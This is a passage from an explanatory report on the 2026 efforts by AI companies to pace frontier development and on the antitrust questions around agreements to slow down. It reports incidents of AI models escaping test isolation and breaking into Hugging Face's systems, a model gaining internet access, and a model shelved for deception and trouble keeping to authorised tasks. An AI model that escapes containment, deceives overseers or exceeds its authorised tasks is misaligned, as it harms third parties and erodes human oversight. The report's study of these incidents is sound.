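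A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. In May 2026 OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds. Anthropic gave up its broader promise before the situation it feared had arisen. Both companies may have had good reasons, since they wrote the original thresholds with little idea of how the technology would develop. But a rival deciding whether to slow down cannot rely much on a promise that the other company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic must publish any new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, so competitors might get no warning. A notice period of several months would give them time to react, and would make the policy more of a commitment device.

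## The 2026 calls by AI companies to slow development, and what followed

Safety frameworks mainly cover how a company will handle its own dangerous models. In the second half of 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to argue that the whole industry was moving too fast and that competition kept each company from slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed some of their work despite the competition.

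### The employees' statement

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

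The statement's website lists 1,171 signatories. (Fudenberg and Koh give 1,386, probably because they counted on a different date.) They include senior leaders such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. But the signatories who added comments did so in a personal capacity, and no company took on any obligation.

The employees' request was also limited to the means to slow down, which a person can support while thinking it is too early to use them. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of support for any particular slowdown.

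John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Common knowledge is something everyone knows, knows that the others know, and so on. In the assurance game, a public list of worried people at rival companies could raise each developer's trust in the others, though probably by less than a promise from the companies themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Schulman wanted the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

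### The Hugging Face incident and Amodei's essay

That summer, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of some of its models, with reduced safeguards, when they got past the controls that were supposed to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

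The incident hurt no one and did little economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) still gave it as one of two reasons to slow down. He argued that a group of AI agents that behaved as badly but were more capable could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier developer to act as if this one had happened to it.

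His other reason was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building new models.

Amodei thought the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter made little sense because AI models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026, models could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he thought researchers could study those failures directly and even an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. The theoretical models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety knowledge keeps growing during a delay. Amodei was in effect claiming that this assumption had become true, though it could become false again if the lessons from today's models don't carry over to much more capable ones.

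Amodei wanted outsiders to confirm that companies were taking enough time to make their models safe. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
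3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, which was to let others monitor it, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. Monitoring does not itself slow development. It lets others check whether a developer is keeping a promise to slow down, which is valuable in an assurance game, but in September Anthropic had not made such a promise.

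### What the other executives endorsed

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three of Amodei's best-known competitors, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, responded within nine hours. Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Altman runs OpenAI, and Hassabis co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind.

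| Person | What they endorsed | What they undertook to do that day |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | All three steps | Admit embedded evaluators |
| Musk | The essay in general ("Dario is right") | Nothing |
| Altman | The need to pace the frontier | Admit embedded evaluators |
| Hassabis | The essay's direction, with details still to work out | Nothing |

Altman's post, which Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, reproduced, called the evaluators "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. It contained no promise about speed. Altman also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). (Lawyers dispute whether competitors need such an exemption before they can agree to slow down.)

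In an interview released the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Giving up a large, early stock offering is a more costly signal than a social media post, although a company can also have commercial reasons for waiting.

Berkowitz suggested that the companies may also have agreed so suddenly because they hoped to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. Members of Congress wanted to act before the November elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI. But a sincerely worried company would also want rules that bind everyone, so its support for them doesn't show which motive is stronger.

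David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down immediately instead of asking for laws first. If they refused, he wrote, that would show their appeals were a bid for "regulatory capture", or rules that favour the companies they regulate. Sacks had spent the day promoting the argument that slowing down lets America's adversaries catch up, so he was probably questioning the companies' sincerity more than asking them to slow down.

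A company that slows down alone, to its own disadvantage, gives evidence that it means what it says. But a company that refuses may still be sincere, because going first in a prisoner's dilemma can make it lose ground to its rivals and, in Gan's model, reduces the risk far less than a common rule would.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had begun to slow parts of its work before Amodei's essay. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased Astra model, and it paused some internal development, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026). The two-week training pause described in the previous section followed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, attributed the new precautions to the Hugging Face incident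 and the early evidence about Astra. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety work.

In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it dealt with a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI disclosed this on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. By then it had stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training, a change Campbell (2026) reported on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI can also now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

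During the second pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

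These steps answer part of Sacks's challenge, because OpenAI took them without a law or an agreement with its rivals. But each one followed a problem with OpenAI's own models. A company already has reason to fix a model that breaks into other people's computers, because it faces lawsuits and bad publicity. Slowing down when nothing has gone wrong is harder, and OpenAI says it needs others for that. In its paper on democratic governance, OpenAI describes pacing as a combination of collective action among companies and government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier. It promised detailed proposals "soon".

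### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic came closer to that harder case on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay. The company had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January.

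According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it. However, a company can still improve its existing models while it postpones pretraining a new one, so the delay probably sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks. Anthropic had also pushed back the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

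The second measure concerns recursive self-improvement. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei described this as an experiment and a first small step. He proposed that legislation require a much longer wait for models with significantly greater capabilities, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

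Research continues during either wait, because staff can use the previous model. The time lost depends on how much the new model would speed up research. If it would double the speed, researchers lose seven days in a 14-day wait, because the work they do in that time would have taken only seven days with the new model. If it would make research only 20 per cent faster, they lose about two days. The table gives the loss for each new model under these two assumptions, which are only illustrative.

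| Length of wait | New model makes research 20% faster | New model doubles research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days lost | 7 days lost |
| 60 days | 10 days lost | 30 days lost |
| 90 days | 15 days lost | 45 days lost |

These numbers help explain why a company might adopt a 14-day wait on its own but ask for a law before accepting a 90-day one. A company with a three-month lead that lost 45 days on each new model would be level with its rival after two models, but if every company lost the same 45 days, none would fall behind.

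The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the 14 days almost worthless. In an earlier post, he had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had likened Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50 when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He calculated that if it takes six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach a point of no return, the waits give humanity 6 × 14 = 84 more days.

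That calculation favours Anthropic because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait. If each new model doubles the speed of research, the gain is 42 days. Häggström's figure of 85 kilometres an hour is about right if all progress stops during each wait and a generation otherwise takes four months, because adding seven days to 120 slows the car from 90 to 85. The proposed legal wait would slow it to between 65 and 72.

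Amodei replies that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. This argument has some merit, because a fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. If a generation took only 14 days with the new model, losing seven days would make it 50 per cent longer. Two weeks might also give evaluators time to find a dangerous flaw before the model helps to build the next one. But if Anthropic's own tests already keep a new model out of capability research for that long, the rule changes little.

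Häggström also rejects the idea that a company's restraint should depend on its rivals. He argues that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do. He sides with those who want the companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a position that Scott Alexander opposes in *Against SURA*. The disagreement is partly about facts. Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Anyone who expects the technology to kill everyone will consider "a competitor would have built it anyway" a poor excuse.

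### How fast Anthropic was moving

On 5 November, between the two essays, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this with Amodei's calls for a slowdown.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

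The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress is now twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

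The estimate is uncertain. It covers well-specified tasks, and progress on open-ended work may be slower. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to such tests than other companies' are.

Readers also cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Publishing the evidence that would best show the public why the industry should slow down might therefore speed the industry up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion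 that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

Mowshowitz also pointed out that much depends on models the public has never seen. Someone who looks only at released models can argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that hard to believe, and recent additions to them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of hidden progress can undermine pacing.

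Nearly all the progress METR measured came before the September essay, in which Amodei gave the acceleration as his first reason for slowing down. At that point Anthropic had promised only to admit evaluators, so the finding does not prove that it broke its word. The estimate is more useful as a baseline for judging later restraint. If Anthropic stopped all progress for six weeks each year, a pace of 2 would fall to about 1.8.

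The pace of AI progress also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, because a doubling of that pace is one of the conditions that activate the company's promises about competitors. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less certain, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Without METR, outsiders would have had only Anthropic's own measurement to tell them whether its extra duties had begun.

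### Whether leading the race makes others safer

Anthropic justifies racing by arguing that it can lead a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way this happens. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about their reason. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He admits that a company in the lead has more influence over the others but also accelerates the whole field.

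Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages its rivals to do both. This is a bad trade if even the best company's precautions are far too weak, as Mowshowitz believes. Amodei concedes that racing to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for leading. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

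The events of September offer some support to each side. Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators two and a half hours after Amodei's essay appeared, which fits the idea of a race to the top. But admitting evaluators slows a company down very little and may please recruits and customers, whereas a rival can get ahead by refusing to copy a long delay. The race to the top therefore seems likely to spread precautions that put a company at little disadvantage, and much less likely to spread a slowdown.

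The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that companies can restrain themselves even when their leaders mean well. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives feed a race to the bottom but said Anthropic was winning it. In a newsletter about the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he noted that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock offering. He added that bank inspectors, to whom Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators, are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Anthropic went public in November, less than two weeks before the second essay. The Straits Times' report lists investor pressure among the things AI companies have to balance against safety, and treats the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of that pressure.

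### China and the limits of acting alone

The best-known argument against any American slowdown is that China would catch up. Berkowitz observed that no one in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei accepts part of the argument. He wrote in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian states, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. He also thinks a complete pause in AI development is infeasible and undesirable. But in his November essay he replied that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as limits on chip exports, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with him on this.

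The argument applies much more strongly to a joint slowdown than to one company's. Suppose the leading American developer is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of the best Chinese one. If it stops alone, it loses its lead after three months, but the rival keeps the United States six months ahead of China however long the stop lasts. If both American companies stop for nine months, the United States loses its lead. A company acting alone is therefore more at risk from its American rival than from China, and can keep its lead only if its delays are short, like those OpenAI and Anthropic have tried.

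An agreement among American companies would remove each company's fear of being overtaken by the others and allow a longer delay, up to their nine-month lead over China. Once they had used up that lead, they could keep development slow only if China also slowed down or fell further behind, and companies cannot arrange either without governments.

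## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

An agreement among the leading American AI companies to slow down might be illegal. US antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, because customers usually pay more and get less as a result. A joint promise to delay releasing models can look like such an agreement, even if the companies make it to prevent a disaster.

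The main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. They condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or *per se*, including agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide customers or limit output. Companies cannot defend these by showing good results. Courts weigh most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition, and the companies can respond by showing that it also benefits competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits.

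A good motive is a weaker legal defence than one might expect. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the engineers were in effect arguing that competition was bad, and Congress had already decided in favour of it. The race models described earlier support a similar argument about AI. That argument may be right, but a company that relied on it in court would be offering the kind of defence the Court rejected.

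The strongest reason to slow down is to protect everyone, including people who buy nothing from AI companies, but that benefit is the hardest to count under the rule of reason. A company could argue instead that people buy more AI when they trust it, which is a benefit within the market.

### Four kinds of cooperation

| Cooperation | Example | Main danger to competition | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
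| Sharing incident reports | A company tells its rivals how a model escaped from a test environment | The reports reveal unreleased products or release dates | Rule of reason, usually lawful |
| Testing one another's models | Two companies exchange access and publish what they find | A company gains a say over its rival's releases | Rule of reason, usually lawful |
| Common safety standards | Every member's models must pass the same biological weapons test | Members design a test that outsiders cannot pass | Rule of reason, sometimes unlawful |
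| A limit on speed | Nobody trains a model above a certain size before a certain date | Customers get weaker products than competition would have given them | Courts might condemn it outright |

Sharing incident reports is the easiest form of cooperation to justify legally. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause legal problems. A report on how a model broke out of its test environment is similar, provided the company leaves out its commercial plans.

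Standards are riskier because companies can use them against competitors. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with their own recruits, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favour in 1988, even though the steel companies had said that plastic was a fire hazard.

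Courts might treat a limit on speed as a limit on output, which they condemn outright. But they usually reserve that treatment for agreements they know well, and they have little experience of rivals openly postponing a dangerous technology. In a partial precedent from 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay them, and the carmakers settled without a trial. As in an AI slowdown, rivals had allegedly agreed not to outdo each other, but the carmakers' agreement delayed a technology that protected the public, while AI companies would be delaying the one that endangers it.

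A shared safety standard can delay releases about as much as an agreement to slow down. If every developer agrees to run a set of tests that takes six weeks, each new model arrives six weeks later, just as it would if they had agreed to wait. The tests are easier to defend, because they have a purpose besides delay and a developer that finds a faster way to run them can release sooner. But for the same reason they do less to end the race, as in Gan's model, where a safety requirement alone leaves most of the danger in place. The form of cooperation with the least legal risk is therefore also likely to slow development the least.

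### Slowing down without an agreement

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company can slow down alone and take its rivals' behaviour into account. Pacing of the kind Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which firms watch each other but never communicate, would probably be lawful. But when racing is also stable, the firms need some way to settle on pacing. The obvious way is to discuss it, but discussion creates the legal risk.

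Public statements can also create antitrust risk. In 2006 the FTC settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to signal how a price war with its only rival might end. The FTC treated the signal as an invitation to collude, although it had no proof that the rival had accepted. A company that announces "we will slow down if our competitors do" gives the kind of assurance that the second game in the first section requires, but its announcement is also close to what Valassis did.

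### Cooperation already under way

Competing AI companies have cooperated on safety for years without an exemption from antitrust law. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and capabilities that could endanger the public. Under the agreement, one company can warn the others about a new jailbreak before attackers try it elsewhere, without disclosing prices or release dates.

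In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models, and each published its findings in August. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

| Tester | What it found in the other company's models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or biological weapons. |
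| OpenAI | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and declined up to 70 per cent of questions in a test of factual accuracy. |

Anthropic also found that every model except o3, including its own, showed some sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

A rival is in some ways a good tester. It has the skill to find faults and gains commercially from finding them, unlike an independent evaluator that depends on the developer for access. But when two companies test each other, each has a reason to go easy on the other in the hope of similar treatment. The 2025 reports were frank enough to suggest that this was not a serious problem, although both companies were testing models already on sale, so neither could delay the other's next release.

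*OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, disclosed at a Washington briefing in September 2026 that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. Lehane said that collective safety mattered more than obtaining an exemption, and compared the work to that of aviation companies, which have cooperated on safety for decades. The comparison supports sharing incident reports and setting standards more than it supports agreeing to slow down, since aircraft makers do not agree on how quickly to improve their planes.

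On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. Their models had found weaknesses in it. The companies had reported these to the US government and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research. The statement did not announce a pause, but said the companies had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. That month, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because others would make the same discoveries.

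Adopting these safeguards goes a little further than exchanging information, because they limit what customers can do with the products. If each company chose its safeguards independently, Section 1 does not apply. If the companies agreed on them, a court would probably weigh the limit against its benefits, and a narrow restriction on developing attacks should be easy to defend. The government's involvement would not settle the matter, because the Supreme Court held in a 1940 case about oil companies that tacit approval by officials does not make an unlawful agreement lawful.

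### The request for an exemption

None of this cooperation includes a public agreement on the speed of development, which is where an exemption would matter most. Anthropic told investors in October 2026, in the document it filed before selling shares, that most of its plan for pacing had to apply across the industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read this to mean that the company would admit embedded evaluators by itself but would not slow down by itself. (A month later it announced that it had postponed a training run, so it was willing to slow down a little.)

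Amodei initially made a modest request, writing in his September essay that it would help if the government mediated safety discussions between companies or issued "a narrow waiver" for some of them. This is compatible with Altman's view that safety work does not have to wait for an exemption, because much of that work is already lawful, while an agreement to limit the speed of development may not be.

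The companies later made an apparently more ambitious request to the government. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. "Moat-digging" means building barriers that keep competitors out.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had expressed similar doubts on 15 September. He said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for new regulations, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that another senior American official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear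 more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

In Congress, Republican Senator Josh Hawley also opposed an exemption, saying at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). President Trump had rejected the calls for regulation too.

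Some senators had a narrower idea. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that earlier in the year they had secured a limited exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill. Kitson describes a proposal by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff that would cover sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. It would remove doubt about cooperation that is probably lawful anyway, but would not cover an agreement to slow down.

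### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down and so reducing the value of paid subscriptions. Their lawyers want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

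The plaintiffs rely heavily on what the companies' leaders said in public. Huamani reports their claim that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, the day of Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged agreement as public. According to *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026), the plaintiffs also allege that the agreement began to form months earlier.

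The claim looks weak on the public evidence. None of the four leaders promised that day to slow down, and praising an essay is not the same as agreeing to do what it proposes. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the slowdown made their subscriptions worse, even though the companies kept releasing stronger models. Private messages or records of the talks Lehane disclosed could strengthen the claim, and the plaintiffs will get to see them if the judge lets the case proceed.

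The companies' later behaviour could also become evidence. When rivals act alike, courts look for signs of a hidden agreement, such as a company acting against its own interest in a way that would make sense only if the others did the same. OpenAI can explain its pauses by pointing to problems with its own models. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The sacrifice that makes such a delay a convincing sign of sincerity could also help a plaintiff argue that the companies conspired.

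Companies that unlawfully agreed to slow down could owe large damages. Suppose that 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month and that a slowdown makes a year's subscription worth 5 per cent less. Their combined loss would be $240 million. Antitrust law triples that to $720 million, and a court can make any one defendant pay all of it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the company could pay, but business customers might bring larger claims. A criminal case could also lead to prison sentences, though prosecutors mostly reserve those for secret cartels and would be unlikely to seek them over a safety agreement made publicly.

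The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety. He objects to the companies setting the rules, which is a reasonable concern even if the lawsuit fails. A class action filed in September would not usually get past its opening motions by December, so a ruling on whether the companies broke the law is probably a long way off.

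### Legal routes short of a new exemption

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier developers have more room to work together than the dispute over an antitrust waiver suggests, and that existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

| Route | Protection | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department review letter or FTC advisory opinion | The agency says in advance whether it expects to challenge a plan | Private plaintiffs and states can still sue, and the agency can change its mind |
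| Registered joint research venture | Courts must use the rule of reason, and damages are not tripled | Agreements that restrict members' other research generally get no protection |
| Registered standards body | The body gets the same protection as a research venture | The companies that take part do not share it |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Companies have a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement | The government must sponsor it for national defence and supervise it |
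| A law or regulation that sets the limit | Companies obey the rule and need no agreement with each other | Congress or a regulator must act |

In the subscription example, registering a research venture would cut the possible damages from $720 million to $240 million. That could make joint work on detecting deception in models much less risky. Registration would not help with a promise to slow capability research, because the law excludes most agreements that restrict what members do outside the venture.

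Review letters are quicker to arrange than legislation, and during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 the agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. But a letter would not have stopped the subscribers from suing. It also offers little security for an agreement that must last for years, since a new administration could withdraw the government's support.

The Defense Production Act offers the strongest existing protection against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment. Officials must attend the meetings and keep records, and the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the same purpose. These conditions would help stop companies from using safety talks to discuss prices. However, Congress wrote the law mainly to increase supplies in an emergency,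 so lawyers would dispute whether it can cover an agreement to slow AI development. The government would also have to want the agreement, and an administration that calls the request an attempt to shut out competitors does not seem to want one.

Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows them all down, because joint petitions to the government are generally exempt from antitrust liability. This is probably the safest way to get a binding limit on how fast they develop AI.

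### Whether an exemption would protect incumbents

In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of antitrust experts' answers on whether AI companies need an exemption to coordinate a slowdown. Most opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One feared that agencies would start trading off competition against safety, which they lack the expertise to do and which the engineers' case may forbid. Another warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber did not name the experts or say how many gave each answer, so the collection is only a rough guide to professional opinion.

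The case for an exemption is that the other routes are inadequate. Review letters do not stop private lawsuits, registered ventures do not cover limits on the pace of development, and a law could take years to pass. One expert who opposed an exemption conceded that without one, fear of legal trouble might discourage even useful cooperation. If AI research is accelerating as much as METR's estimate suggests, a delay of a year or two in clarifying the law could matter a great deal.

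Opponents of an exemption suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one "a ruse". Each leading company spends enormous sums on computing power to keep up with the others. If they all slowed down together, they could spend less while charging the same prices, and so profit at their customers' expense.

If four leading companies slow down and everyone else is free to continue, smaller developers can catch up, so the slowdown alone does not support the charge of moat-digging. Incumbents gain protection from newcomers only if the rules also bind newcomers, or are so expensive to follow that only a large company can comply. Ferguson's suspicion of companies that seek both an exemption and regulation is therefore better founded than a complaint about the exemption alone. But a slowdown meant to prevent a catastrophe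 must eventually bind newcomers too, or the danger moves to them, so an effective safety rule can look very similar to one that protects incumbents.

Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by exempting from antitrust law only agreements to delay training or release, barring those agreements from covering prices or customers, requiring companies to publish the terms, and letting any developer join. It could also make the exemption expire after two or three years unless renewed. Congress gave insurers a partial exemption with no end date in 1945 and did not withdraw it from health insurers until 2021.

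## Dividing safety work between the model maker and the firms that build on it

Antitrust law makes it risky for rival developers to agree on limits, but a frontier developer and a downstream firm are supplier and customer, so they can usually divide safety work by contract. Each may still leave a task to the other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a law can make this worse. If the law sets a low safety standard for the downstream firm alone, the developer may cut its own safety work so much that the finished product is less safe than it would be with no law.

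### Two firms, one product

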